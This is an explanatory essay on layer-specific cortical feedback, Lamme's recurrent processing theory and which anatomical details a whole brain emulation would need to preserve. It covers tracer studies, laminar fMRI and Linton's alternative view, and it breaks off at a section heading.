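# Layer-specific cortical feedback and whether a conscious brain emulation must keep it

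## Cortical layers, feedback and brain emulation

The cerebral cortex is the folded sheet of nerve cells that covers a mammal's brain. In most places it has six layers, and the fibres that connect its areas tend to end in particular layers. Signals from the senses arrive mostly in layer 4, in the middle, while feedback, which returns from later stages of processing to earlier ones, arrives mostly above and below it. According to neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory (RPT), perception becomes conscious only when feedback sets up loops between sensory areas. The theory therefore bears on whole brain emulation, the proposal to copy a particular brain into software. An emulation could reproduce all the feedback signals but deliver them to the wrong part of each cell, or use model cells that have no separate parts. Nobody has settled whether this would change what the emulation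 experiences, if it experiences anything.

### Layers and pyramidal cells

Anatomists number the layers from the surface inwards. In humans, the layers together are two to four millimetres thick. Layer 1 has very few cell bodies and consists largely of incoming fibres and the topmost branches of cells in deeper layers. Layers 2 and 3, which often blend into each other, provide much of the output to other cortical areas. Layer 4 receives most of the input from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain through which nearly all sensory signals except smell reach the cortex. The large cells of layer 5 send signals out of the cortex to areas including the brainstem and spinal cord, and many cells in layer 6 send signals back to the thalamus.

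Most cortical neurons are pyramidal cells, named for the shape of their cell bodies. Like other neurons, a pyramidal cell receives input on branches called dendrites and sends output along a single fibre, the axon, which meets other cells at junctions called synapses. Short basal dendrites spread out around the cell body, and one long apical dendrite rises towards the surface of the cortex, usually ending in a tuft of fine branches in layer 1. The apical dendrite of a layer 5 cell may cross a millimetre of tissue, so the cell can receive signals in almost every layer above its body. Anatomists assign a neuron to a layer by the position of its cell body, which does not reliably indicate where its input comes from.

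Feedforward and feedback pathways end mostly in different cortical layers, as two areas at the back of the brain show. V1, the primary visual cortex, receives signals from the eyes through the thalamus, mainly in layer 4. Cells in layer 4 excite cells in layers 2 and 3, and some of these send feedforward input to layer 4 of the neighbouring area, V2. V2 also sends axons back to V1, and this interareal feedback ends mainly in layer 1 and the deep layers, with little in layer 4. Anatomists call this preference for particular layers laminar targeting. It has exceptions, but many fibres from V2 reach the apical tufts of V1 cells, while much of the input from the eyes arrives nearer the cell bodies.

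### Recurrent processing theory

Lamme's argument starts from the speed of vision. In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), Lamme estimated that each level of the visual system needs about 10 milliseconds, so a new image affects the whole brain within 100 to 150 milliseconds. Neurons respond selectively to motion, colour or even faces from their first spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal). This forward sweep can prepare a movement, but it does not seem to produce conscious sight. Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema had cautiously reached the same conclusion in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (2000), writing that the forward sweep is "probably incapable" of yielding awareness and that "in many cases" a stimulus needs recurrent processing before it can enter consciousness.

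Lamme later divided normal vision into four stages, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) describes. Signals first pass forward within the visual system, then travel far enough forward to influence action. In the third stage, they return to earlier visual areas, so that V2, for example, acts on V1 while V1 is still responding to the image. In the fourth, the loops spread through the brain, including the frontal and parietal areas that support attention and report. Lamme places conscious seeing at the third stage and regards its local loops as necessary and sufficient for it. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues' rival global neuronal workspace theory requires the fourth stage for conscious seeing.

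The argument that visual awareness requires feedback rests largely on timing. A magnetic pulse over the back of the head disrupts awareness when it comes about 100 milliseconds after the image, well after the first signals have passed through V1. A pulse over higher visual areas is effective earlier, as expected if the pulse over V1 disrupts signals returning from those areas. Recordings from monkeys also support the argument. In *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (2001), Hans Supèr, Henk Spekreijse and Lamme found that V1 activity later than 100 milliseconds after a stimulus was selectively weaker when the animal failed to see it.

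It is much harder to show that local recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, because a local loop that never reaches frontal cortex also never leads to a report. Lamme argues for sufficiency by elimination. Reportable vision involves both recurrence and frontal activity, but masked images, which people do not see, can also activate frontal neurons. Lamme concludes that recurrence must be the decisive ingredient. Lamme adds that recurrence makes connected neurons active at the same time, which is the condition for synaptic change and learning. But the argument by elimination shows only that frontal activity is not enough without recurrence. It leaves open whether recurrence is enough without frontal activity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a workspace theorist can grant that local loops are necessary and still deny that they suffice.

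Experiments have not settled whether consciousness is recurrent processing. When experimenters added more trials without any figure, monkeys became more reluctant to report one, and the recurrent signals in V1 then appeared even on trials where the animal reported nothing. In a human study, half the participants, who had been attending to a stream of letters, said afterwards that they had not noticed squares in the background, although the squares had set off recurrent activity in their visual areas. Lamme takes such cases as possible experience without report, but they could equally be recurrence without experience. *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010), a reply to Lamme, argues that it is neither, because people may consciously grasp the gist of a scene from the forward sweep alone and invisible objects can evoke recurrent processing. Lamme insists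 only that neural evidence should count for as much as behaviour, not that the definition of consciousness as recurrent processing is correct.

In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) timed the start of recurrence in the human brain. They showed people 24 photographs of everyday objects, each followed by a mask, a rapid series of meaningless textures. The mask came either 17 milliseconds after the photograph, early enough to disrupt recurrent processing, or 600 milliseconds after it, when the recurrent processing of interest had finished. They recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) in 31 people and blood-flow changes (fMRI) in 27, and trained classifiers to identify from the recordings which object a person had been shown.

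Classifiers could identify the object from about 70 milliseconds under both conditions. Accuracy became higher with the late mask at about 110 milliseconds, and the gap was widest at 230 milliseconds. From about 120 milliseconds, a classifier trained on one condition also did much worse on the other, so the early mask had changed the form of the brain's response to the object as well as its strength. Xie and colleagues conclude that recurrence shapes vision from roughly 100 milliseconds, which fits Lamme's timetable well.

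The inference depends on the assumption that an early mask spares the forward sweep. The study's "recurrence" is also broader than feedback from V2 to V1, since it includes connections within an area and loops that pass through subcortical structures, and the fMRI analysis pools V1, V2 and V3. The study did not measure awareness either. In the EEG sessions, participants still chose the right object on about 79 per cent of test trials with the early mask, against 88 per cent with the late one, so many of the early-masked objects were very likely visible. The study is good evidence about when recurrence starts, but it does not show which fibres carry it, in which layers they end, or whether it makes anything conscious.

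Lamme's theory also leaves out layers. Lamme describes recurrence as an exchange between higher and lower areas, and within areas, through feedback and horizontal connections. He leaves open which aspect of recurrence is necessary for consciousness, and whether prolonged activity in high-level neurons might be sufficient even without recurrence. The theory alone is therefore not enough to determine which synapses an emulation must copy.

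### Emulation and its levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is still the standard account of what such an engineer would be attempting. In their terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outputs, whereas an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some suitable level of description. In their formal version, a brain has a state x(t) that changes under input I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X and rule F simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. Brains are probably chaotic, so no model would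 track one exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise.

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as a "suitable level of description". The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels, from high-level modules of the kind found in classic AI (level 1) to quantum interactions (level 11). A level 3 model tracks the average activity of neurons or groups of neurons. Level 4 adds individual spikes and the changing states of synapses, typically treating each cell as a single compartment. Level 5 adds ion channels, currents and voltages, and divides each cell into compartments that represent stretches of its membrane. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals within the compartments. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants expected emulation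 to need something between levels 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought parts of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first.

The step from level 4 to level 5 is the important one for feedback. A point neuron, which is a model cell without spatial parts, combines all its inputs in one place. Suppose a V1 cell receives input of strength 3 from the eyes and 2 from V2. A simple point neuron adds them to 5, and would respond the same way to 5 from the eyes and nothing from V2, or the reverse. In a compartment model, the two signals can enter at different places, each with its own voltage, and current flows between these places. If the apical part also responds nonlinearly, for example by amplifying strong input more than proportionally, the cell's output depends on which part received which input. Any theory on which apical input strengthens a cell's response to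 its feedforward input needs at least this much structure.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought it possible that computation in dendrites is significant and "cannot be reduced into a point cell model". Even then, an emulation would not necessarily have to copy every dendritic branch. They also cite a review which found that model cells with a few compartments can handle most computations of known biological relevance, with the possible exception of some forms of nonlinear dendritic processing. Using such cells would take far fewer compartments than using about one per synapse, which would require about 10^15 for a human brain, or ten thousand for each of its roughly 10^11 neurons.

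In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) keep the distinction between simulation and emulation, and rank compartment models above point neurons on their scale of neuronal accuracy. They consider which biological details a faithful emulation needs to be a central question that is still unresolved. They leave out consciousness altogether. Sandberg and Bostrom had listed "mind emulation", a copy with the same kind of subjective experience as the original, among their criteria of success, but they too set it aside because it was poorly understood. Emulation researchers have thus ranked models by detail without establishing how much detail would preserve conscious experience.

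### What keeping the laminar wiring can mean

Someone who wants a brain emulation to keep a feedback synapse might mean its depth below the cortical surface or the type of cell it joins. For example, a fibre from V2 may form a synapse in layer 1 of V1 with a layer 5 pyramidal cell rather than a nearby inhibitory neuron. The synapse's depth does not determine which type of cell it joins, because dendrites of both types run through layer 1.

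They might instead care that the fibre contacts the apical tuft and not a basal dendrite, which is called compartment-specific targeting. Depth is an unreliable guide to this as well, because the apical dendrite of a layer 5 cell passes through layer 4, where a synapse on it may lie right beside one on another cell's basal dendrite.

Finally, they may want to keep the effect of the synapse. Driving inputs can make a cell fire by themselves, while modulatory inputs only change its response to other input. Anatomy does not determine a synapse's effect. Sandberg and Bostrom note that some synapses are "silent" because their membrane lacks a particular receptor, yet look like working ones in electron micrographs. A scan could therefore record every synapse's position correctly and still get the effects wrong. Quite different sets of electrical properties can also produce the same activity in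 a cell, so an emulation could have the wrong properties and still get the activity right.

In software, these anatomical details affect the simulation only if the program uses them. An emulation might store its connections in a file with one line per synapse, giving the source cell, the target cell and its type, the compartment, the strength, the transmission delay and the depth. If the program never reads the depth, deleting that column leaves every simulated voltage the same at every step. The compartment column also has no effect in a point-neuron model, but in a model with active dendrites, moving V2's synapses from the tuft to the basal dendrites can change when cells fire.

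Cortical depth affects a running emulation only if some computation uses it. A program might calculate signal delays from distance, or model the electric fields and diffusing chemicals between cells, for which Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a spatial grid may be necessary. Depth can also help researchers build the model, because neuroscientists often estimate connections from the overlap of axons and dendrites. Once the list of connections is complete, the model can run without depth. Either way, the chip that runs the program has no cortical layers, which matters only to those who think consciousness depends on the physical structure itself.

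If RPT is at least roughly right, which of these facts must an emulation preserve to see consciously as the original did? One answer is that any feedback is enough, as long as it affects activity in sensory areas. A more demanding answer is that the feedback must arrive in a separate apical compartment and amplify the cell's response to its feedforward input. The most demanding answer is that the physical wiring itself must be preserved, so a program that only computes the wiring's effects would not be enough.

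## Where feedback arrives and how regular the pattern is

Anatomists often summarise the wiring of the cortex by saying that feedback goes to layers 1 and 6 and feedforward input goes to layer 4. Such a rule could help engineers building an emulation to fill the gaps that any brain scan will leave. It describes where most fibres end fairly well in macaque monkeys, but less well in cats and rodents. For any species, it does not specify which cells the fibres contact, or on which of their branches.

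### Tracing where pathways begin and end

Anatomists follow a pathway by injecting a tracer into the cortex of a living animal and later looking for it under a microscope. An anterograde tracer enters cell bodies and travels along their axons, so it shows which layers a pathway ends in. A retrograde tracer enters at the ends of axons and travels back to the cell bodies, so it shows where a pathway begins. Cell bodies are much easier to count than the fine branches of an axon, so several of the most precise figures in this field describe where pathways begin rather than where they end.

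Khalil, Saint Louis and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Corticocortical Inputs to Ferret Area 18*, injected part of the cholera toxin molecule into area 18, the ferret's counterpart of V2. They waited seven to ten days, cut the brains into slices 40 micrometres thick and plotted the labelled cells in higher areas. In the five animals whose injections stayed inside area 18, 50 to 61 per cent of the labelled cells in area 19, the largest source of feedback, lay below layer 4, and 23 to 41 per cent lay above it. Feedback in ferrets thus comes from both the upper and the deep layers, but more from the deep ones.

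The rule about endings comes from work on monkeys in the 1960s and 1970s. *Anatomy of hierarchy* (Markov, Vezoli and colleagues, 2013) reviews this work, including a 1979 study by Kathleen Rockland and Deepak Pandya. Pathways that run forward from the early visual areas start mostly in cells above layer 4 and end in layer 4, while those that run back start mostly below layer 4 and end outside it. Rockland and Pandya interpreted the forward pathways as feedforward, by analogy with the fibres from the thalamus, and the others as feedback.

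In 1991, Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen used the results of hundreds of earlier macaque studies to classify pathways by the layers where they end, as D'Souza and Burkhalter (2017) describe in *A Laminar Organization for Selective Cortico-Cortical Communication*. A pathway counted as feedforward if its endings were densest in layer 4, even if it also reached other layers. One that ended mainly in the upper and deep layers counted as feedback, and one that ended about equally in all layers counted as lateral, joining areas of the same rank. Felleman and Van Essen then arranged the visual areas in a hierarchy that fitted these labels.

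A hierarchy built in this way is poor evidence that feedback avoids layer 4, because avoiding layer 4 is what makes a pathway count as feedback. The classification still has some empirical content, since the labels could have contradicted one another and mostly did not. A later analysis of the same data confirmed a strong hierarchical order, but according to Markov and colleagues it also found about 150,000 orderings that fitted equally well. Independent support has to come from measurements that don't depend on layers. D'Souza and Burkhalter give one example from the mouse, where the anatomical ranking of three visual areas agrees with the size of their receptive fields, the regions of the visual scene to which single cells respond, which get larger at higher levels of the hierarchy.

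Markov and colleagues replaced the three categories with a number. They injected two fluorescent dyes into various areas of 26 macaques and counted the labelled cells above and below layer 4 in every area that projected to the injected spot. Their measure, SLN, is the share of these cells that lie above layer 4:

SLN = upper cells / (upper cells + deep cells) × 100%

In a purely feedforward pathway, all the projecting cells would lie above layer 4, and in a purely feedback one, none would. Real pathways fall in between. Among cells projecting to MT, an area specialised for motion, 94 per cent of those in V2 lay above layer 4, but only 62 per cent of those in V4. Among entorhinal cells projecting to area 7A in the parietal lobe, 2 per cent lay above layer 4. Direction in the hierarchy is therefore a matter of degree, at least judging by where the fibres originate.

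The same study found that the upward and downward streams in the upper layers come from separate sets of cells and run from point to point, while both streams in the deep layers are more diffuse. Rockland (2022), in *Notes on Visual Cortical Feedback and Feedforward Connections*, cites the most direct test, in which researchers injected one dye into V1 and another into V4. Both dyes appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of the labelled cells in V2 and 2.2 per cent of those in V3. A macaque V2 cell that sends feedback to V1 therefore very rarely sends the same signal up to V4.

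Rockland also warns against treating V1 as the model for the rest of the cortex, calling it "something of an outlier". V1 gets its feedforward input from the thalamus rather than from another cortical area, and it has no lower cortical area to send feedback to. Yet much of the evidence on feedback and consciousness concerns V1.

### Exceptions to the rule

The rule is less reliable for feedforward connections than for feedback. In cats, according to D'Souza and Burkhalter's review, fibres from V1 to areas 18 and 19 end most densely in layers 2 and 3 and only weakly in layer 4. Under Felleman and Van Essen's criteria, this pathway would count as descending, although it carries signals up from V1. Another pathway in cats, from V1 to a region further forward, ends preferentially in layer 4, as in monkeys. In rats, fibres from V1 to higher visual areas end about equally in layers 2 to 5, a pattern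 that would count as lateral in a macaque. Feedback in rats is closer to the standard pattern and is densest in layers 1 and 6.

Ranking mouse areas requires another measure. D'Souza, Burkhalter and colleagues divided the density of incoming fibres in layers 2 to 4 by their density in layer 1. By this ratio, V1 ranks below an area called LM, and LM ranks below another called PM. Layers 2 to 4 together seem to do in mice what the middle layers do in primates. But the feedforward pathway from LM to PM also ends in layer 1, where feedback is supposed to end. The cells that send feedforward and feedback projections aren't separated by depth in mice either. In LM, cells that project down to V1 are mixed with cells that project up to another area, mostly in layers 2 to 4, though very few cells project both ways.

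D'Souza and Burkhalter nevertheless see a common pattern across mammals, with feedforward fibres densest in layers 3 and 4 and feedback fibres densest in layer 1. The cat and rat results suggest that the feedforward part is overstated. The feedback part has better support.

Even in macaques, single axons do not always follow the layer pattern. Rockland notes that feedforward fibres from V2 to MT end in layer 1 as well as layer 4, and that feedback fibres from V2 and MT to V1 often give off side branches, usually in layer 5. Fibres from the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with many visual areas, typically spread over several layers of V2. How often single axons spread in this way is unknown. The fibres from V2 to V1 also vary in structure. Some are about 0.3 micrometres thick, unbranched and without myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds conduction, while others are more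 than 1 micrometre thick, heavily myelinated and branched, with clusters of large endings. An emulation that gave all of V2's feedback the same transmission delay would therefore get some of the timing wrong, whichever layers the feedback reached.

Layer 1 also receives much besides feedback. In mouse V1, it gets visual signals from the lateral geniculate nucleus, the thalamic relay for the eyes, and signals about the animal's own running from the mouse's equivalent of the pulvinar. Summary percentages make these inputs easy to overlook. Petro and Muckli (2017), in *The laminar integration of sensory inputs with feedback signals in human cortex*, state that 90 per cent of the inputs to layer 1 come from long-range feedback. D'Souza and Burkhalter give a similar figure for excitatory synapses in layer 1 of cat V1, but they count long-range fibres from the thalamus as well as from other cortical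 areas. The share from interareal feedback must therefore be smaller, though neither review gives the amount.

Feedback also varies along the cortical surface. Layer 1 of mouse V1 contains a repeating pattern of patches rich in one type of receptor for acetylcholine, a chemical messenger. Fibres from the lateral geniculate nucleus and from two higher visual areas end more densely in these patches than in the gaps between them, and the cells beneath the patches respond best to different stimuli than the cells beneath the gaps. Two feedback synapses at the same depth may therefore belong to different circuits.

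### The cells that feedback contacts

Some feedback does not reach pyramidal cells directly. Electron microscopy in macaques shows that about 14 per cent of the contacts that fibres from V2 make in V1 are on inhibitory cells. Rockland reports the same proportion for feedback from V4 to V2 and for feedforward fibres from V1 to V2. Most of the other contacts are on dendritic spines, the small knobs where pyramidal cells receive excitatory input. A microscopist can usually identify a spine, but not the pyramidal cell it belongs to.

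Work on mice suggests that the balance between excitation and inhibition depends on the layer. Interareal fibres excite pyramidal cells and a class of inhibitory cells that contain the protein parvalbumin. D'Souza and Burkhalter report that in layers 2 and 3, most pathways excite the inhibitory cells more strongly than the pyramidal cells. This imbalance is greatest in the most feedforward pathway and shrinks steadily towards the most feedback one. Layer 5 has no such gradient, and its inhibitory cells receive a smaller share of the excitation across all pathways. If an emulator moved a set of feedback synapses from layer 5 to layer 2 and connected them to the cells typical of that layer, the same incoming spikes would recruit more inhibition.

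Feedback can also strengthen a response through inhibitory cells alone. In mice, fibres from the cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, excite cells in V1 that inhibit other inhibitory cells. Those other cells then inhibit the pyramidal cells less, so the pyramidal cells respond more strongly to their preferred orientations. Because this effect doesn't require feedback synapses on the pyramidal cells' apical tufts, showing that feedback amplifies a response isn't enough to identify the synapses responsible.

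The standard picture, with feedback on apical tufts and feedforward input on basal dendrites, does not fit all pyramidal cells. Rockland points out that the apical dendrites of layer 6 cells, and of many feedback cells in layer 5, rise only as far as layer 3. Feedforward fibres ending in layer 4 can contact the far end of these dendrites, while feedback fibres ending in the deep layers can contact parts nearer the cell body, so the standard arrangement may be reversed in these cells. The reach of the apical dendrite also varies among cells that send signals up the hierarchy. When Markov's group filled nine such cells in layer 5 with dye, only four had an apical dendrite that reached layer 1.

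The upper-layer cells that send feedforward signals and those that send feedback all extend an apical dendrite into layer 1, so they may share the same inputs there. Rockland concludes that the distinction between a feedback layer 1 and a feedforward layer 4 is "not clearcut" when one looks at the dendrites instead of the fibres.

### Direct loops between V1 and V2

Conventional tracers mark every cell that projects to the injected spot, whatever it contacts there, so they cannot show whether feedback from V2 reaches the V1 cells that send signals to V2 or only ends among them. This difference matters for a theory of loops. Siu, Balsor and colleagues (2021), in *A direct interareal feedback-to-feedforward circuit in primate visual cortex*, used engineered viruses to answer the question in three macaques.

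Siu and colleagues first injected V1 with two viruses. One carried the gene for a receptor that primate brains lack, and the other the gene for a protein that rabies virus needs to spread. Both genes stay inactive unless the cell contains the enzyme Cre. About three weeks later, they injected V2 with a third virus, which travels backwards along axons and carries the gene for Cre. This virus reached the V1 cells that project to V2, where Cre switched on the other two genes.

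The last injection, again in V1, was a rabies virus lacking a protein it needs to spread between cells. It can enter only cells with the foreign receptor, so it entered only V1 cells that project to V2. Those cells made the missing protein, which let the virus cross backwards over one synapse into the cells that provide their input. The input cells do not make the protein, so the virus could go no further. Every cell it entered glowed green, and the V1 cells where it had started also glowed red, which distinguished them from their input cells.

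Siu and colleagues counted 668 starting cells in V1 and 2,090 green cells in V2. V2 therefore sends direct feedback to the V1 cells that project to it. On average, 54 per cent of the V2 cells lay in layer 5, 40 per cent in layers 2 and 3, and only 5 per cent in layer 6. Earlier tracing had found that the deep part of this feedback comes mostly from layer 6. To reconcile the two results, Siu and colleagues propose that layer 5 cells preferentially contact V1 cells that project to V2, while layer 6 cells mostly contact other V1 cells.

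V1 also receives feedback from V3, V4, V6 and MT, so the experimenters searched all the cortex in front of V2 except the prefrontal part. In two animals they found no green cells there. In the third they found seven, in V3, V3A and MT, which made up 0.6 per cent of all the green cells outside V1. In this animal, however, 17 per cent of the cells the virus started from were in V2. V3A projects to V2 but not to V1, so the green cells in V3A must have been supplying V2, and Siu and colleagues think the others were too.

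The main technical worry is stray labelling, because cells can make a little of the foreign receptor without Cre. Siu and colleagues tested for this in two further animals by leaving out the virus that carries Cre. Green cells then appeared only around the injection, with 80 per cent of them within 400 micrometres of it in one animal and 86 per cent in the other, so stray labelling cannot explain the green cells in V2. The absence of labelled cells in other areas is harder to interpret. By one estimate the virus crosses only about 30 per cent of synapses, so the experiment could have missed areas that contribute very few contacts. The safe conclusion is that direct feedback from other areas to these V1 cells is absent or far sparser than feedback from V2.

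Feedback from V2 is a small part of the input to these cells. Excluding input from within 400 micrometres of the injections, 92 per cent of their direct cortical input came from other cells in V1 and 8 per cent from V2. The experiment shows that a V1 cell which projects to V2 gets input from V2, but not whether that input comes from the same V2 cells it contacts. Siu and colleagues consider an indirect return through other V2 cells more likely, because V1's fibres end mainly in layer 4 and lower layer 3 of V2, while the feedback cells lie mostly in other layers. They also could not tell which layers of V1 contain the feedback contacts. A contact in layers 1 or 2 would probably be on an apical dendrite and one in layers 5 or 6 on a basal dendrite, and the experiment is consistent with both.

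In mice, by contrast, only about half of the direct feedback to comparable V1 cells comes from the areas to which those cells project, according to Siu and colleagues. This fits the broader finding in *Visual cortical areas of the mouse* (Laramée and Boire, 2015) that each visual area connects with all the others much more heavily in mice than in monkeys, mostly in both directions. The mouse is the species in which researchers can most easily manipulate feedback, but its loops appear to be less selective than a monkey's.

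### Activity at different depths

A fibre's ending shows only where its signals can arrive. To find out when they arrive, physiologists push a probe with many contacts through the cortex and record at several depths at once. Matthew Self and colleagues (2013) used this method to study how monkey V1 separates a figure from its background. Petro and Muckli cite the study as evidence that feedback acts on layers 1, 2 and 5 during this task. Feedback to layer 5 fits the side branches that Rockland describes better than it fits the simple summary that feedback goes to layers 1 and 6.

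In recordings that Rockland discusses, contour-related responses appeared first in V4 and about 40 milliseconds later in V1, then continued to develop in both areas together. Because V4 is the higher area, its lead is good evidence for feedback, but it doesn't show which route the signal took. The signal might have come directly from V4 to V1 or passed through V2, and it might have depended on horizontal connections within V1, with feedback only triggering their activity.

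Feedforward and feedback signals also seem to differ in rhythm. Timo van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2014) linked feedback in monkey visual cortex to alpha oscillations and feedforward processing to the faster gamma oscillations. D’Souza and Burkhalter report similar results from recordings in monkeys and from measurements of magnetic fields outside the human head, with feedforward signals at 40 to 90 cycles per second and feedback at 7 to 17. Gamma is strongest in the upper layers and the slower rhythms in the deep ones. But feedback ends in both the upper and the deep layers, so the layer where a rhythm is strongest need not be the layer where the signal entered. In *Four concurrent feedforward and feedback networks with different roles* (2022), Barzegaran and Plomp describe recordings from the layers of six visual areas in awake mice. They found two low-frequency feedback networks active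 at the same time as two feedforward ones. Each network had its own laminar profile, so it would be too simple to speak of a single "feedback layer".

Other mouse experiments have examined how these signals affect the cells that receive them. Vasile, Oude Lohuis and colleagues (2026), in *Direct cortical feedforward and feedback pathways differentially shape visual responses*, imaged cells in V1 and PM at the same time. Feedforward activity was associated with changes that added a roughly fixed amount to a cell's response, while feedback activity was associated more with changes that multiplied it. A modulatory input would be expected to multiply responses, since multiplication has no effect on a silent cell. But high or low activity in either pathway was associated with excitation in some cells and inhibition in others, so knowing that an input is feedback is not enough to predict whether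 it will excite or inhibit a given cell.

Researchers cannot inject tracers into people and rarely have reason to insert probes in them, so they rely on fMRI with very strong magnets. Muckli, Petro and colleagues (2015) showed people natural scenes with one part masked and examined the patch of V1 that corresponds to the mask. This patch gets no information about the scene from the eyes, so any it has must come from elsewhere in the brain. The researchers divided the patch into six depths and trained a classifier to identify the scene from the activity at each depth. It succeeded only at the superficial depths, where feedback would meet the apical tufts.

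Such a result is hard to trust at first because fMRI detects changes in blood oxygen, and blood drains towards large veins on the surface of the cortex. The most common type of scan therefore gives its strongest signal near layer 1 regardless of where the nerve cells are active, as Demirayak, Deshpande and Visscher (2022) explain in *Laminar functional magnetic resonance imaging in vision research*. Muckli and his co-workers addressed this concern by showing that signal strength at a given depth did not predict how well the classifier did there, and that the result held up with a type of scan less sensitive to the large veins.

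Other human studies have found feedback at other depths. Demirayak and colleagues cite experiments on perception and attention that found responses in both the deep and the superficial layers of V1 but not in the middle ones. Visual memories of particular items also evoked activity in the deep and superficial layers of V1, with no such layering in V2 or V3. In an experiment with the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which people see the edges of a triangle that is not there, the extra activity appeared only in the deep layers. Feedback has appeared in the superficial layers only, the deep layers only, or both, and the tasks differ too much to show whether the brain or the method is responsible for the variation. In all of these studies, feedback was absent from the middle layers, as expected from fibre tracing in monkeys.

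Resolution is another limit. One of the sharper scans that Demirayak and colleagues describe measures cubes 0.75 millimetres on a side. Only three or four such cubes fit between the top and bottom of cortex of average thickness, so most contain parts of more than one layer. Petro and Muckli therefore call their six depths coarse approximations that may not match the anatomical layers. Scans that measure blood volume instead of oxygen locate activity better, but they are slower and less sensitive.

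### Why a laminar profile does not identify a cause

Suppose feedback enters V1 only in layer 1 and excites the tufts of layer 5 cells. Those cells fire, and the branches of their axons excite neighbours in layers 2, 3 and 6, so a probe soon picks up activity at nearly every depth. If the feedback instead entered in layer 5 and the activity spread upwards, the recording might look much the same after a few milliseconds. This is a realistic possibility because, as Rockland notes, about 80 per cent of excitatory synapses in the cortex come from local cells.

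An fMRI signal reflects the energy that tissue uses, including energy used by dendrites, so a signal in layer 1 may belong to pyramidal cells whose bodies lie a millimetre deeper. No human method can trace that signal to a single cell. Saying that "layer 1 represents the scene" would therefore be a mistake, because the cells that represent it may fire their spikes from layer 5.

Even knowing exactly where a signal enters would show only which route the brain uses, not whether another would work as well. Testing this would require blocking or moving the input at one site while leaving the rest of the feedback alone. Researchers have silenced whole higher areas and changed the responses of lower ones, which shows that feedback has an effect. As Rockland observes, such experiments do not show how the effect occurs. Experiments on the dendrites themselves come closer, and a later section covers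 them.

### Linton's opposite reading

Supporters of RPT think feedback outside layer 4 helps make vision conscious. In *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map*, Linton (2021) starts from much the same anatomy but assigns conscious vision to layer 4. He argues that the signals from the eyes that arrive in layer 4 are what we see, and that activity in the layers above and below consists of automatic judgements about what we see.

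The argument begins with vergence, the angle by which the two eyes turn inwards to look at something near. Many vision scientists regard it as an important cue to distance and size, and some cells in V1 respond to it. Linton changed people's vergence so gradually that they did not notice their eyes moving. When they then pointed to a target's distance with a hidden hand, they were effectively guessing. In another experiment, the eyes converged from a distance of 50 centimetres to 25 over five seconds, and Linton found no evidence that the target's apparent size changed. He concludes that vergence never affects our visual experience, and affects our judgements only when we know that our eyes have moved, which would mean that V1 processes something we do not see.

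Linton uses the layers of V1 to separate experience from judgement. Sounds can change the preferred orientations of cells in layers 2, 3, 5 and 6, but not of cells in layer 4. He suggests that the simplest arrangement is for layer 4 to carry visual experience and the other layers to interpret it.

Each step of Linton's argument can be disputed. People may fail to use a cue when pointing even though it slightly changes how things look. Even if some activity in V1 is not visual experience, it does not follow that the activity in layer 4 is. The experiments with sound show that layer 4 stays close to the signal from the eyes, but a defender of RPT can accept this and still hold that the signal is unconscious until feedback returns. Late V1 activity is also selectively weakened when monkeys miss a figure, which counts against Linton.

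Linton replies that failing to detect a stimulus is not the same as having no visual experience of it. Lamme similarly treats recurrent activity without a report as possible experience. If both are right to discount reports, missed stimuli are not evidence for either view, and it is hard to see what observation would favour layer 4 over the others. Linton's proposal has much less evidence behind it than RPT, but it shows that a difference between layers can be interpreted in more than one way. The sparing of layer 4 by feedback could mean that layer 4 lacks what consciousness needs, or that it alone is free of additions. If Linton is right, an emulation with misplaced feedback would see as the original did and differ only in how it judged distance, size and sound.

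### What is firm enough to copy

If a scan recorded every synapse in a person's brain, the emulator would not need a rule about layers. Real scans, however, will contain broken fibres and doubtful contacts. General anatomy can help resolve these, but only by indicating which connections are likely.

It is well established that feedback avoids layer 4 in macaques, that it favours layer 1 in the best-studied mammals, and that the cells in macaque V2 that send signals up are almost entirely separate from those that send them down. If a reconstruction sent most of V2's feedback into layer 4 of V1, its makers should suspect an error. But they should not delete a feedback branch in layer 5 or a thalamic fibre in layer 1 just because it departs from the usual pattern. The model should also include the direct contact between V2 and the V1 cells that project to it, though the evidence for this is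 weaker because it comes from three animals and one pair of areas.

All of these facts come from other species. Demirayak and colleagues expect human circuits to differ somewhat even from those of our closest relatives. Layer-resolved imaging supports little beyond the general pattern in human V1 and is too coarse to correct the details.

The layer where a feedback fibre ends does not reliably show which type of cell it contacts, which part of the cell it contacts, or what effect the contact has. A modeller who assumed that every feedback ending in layer 1 contacts a pyramidal tuft would turn some inhibitory connections into excitatory ones, and one who assigned all layer 4 input to basal dendrites would misplace it on many deep cells. These details have to come from measurements of individual synapses, or from assumptions that the modeller can test by changing them and rerunning the model.

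## The view that any effective feedback is enough

On the least demanding view, an emulation keeps what matters about feedback if signals from its higher visual areas change activity in its lower ones as they did in the original brain. Having axons end in a particular layer would then be just one way to produce that change. Most of Lamme's writing on recurrence fits this view, though some counts against it. However, anyone who holds that a feedback loop alone is sufficient for consciousness must accept that very simple systems are conscious.

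### What recurrence has to do

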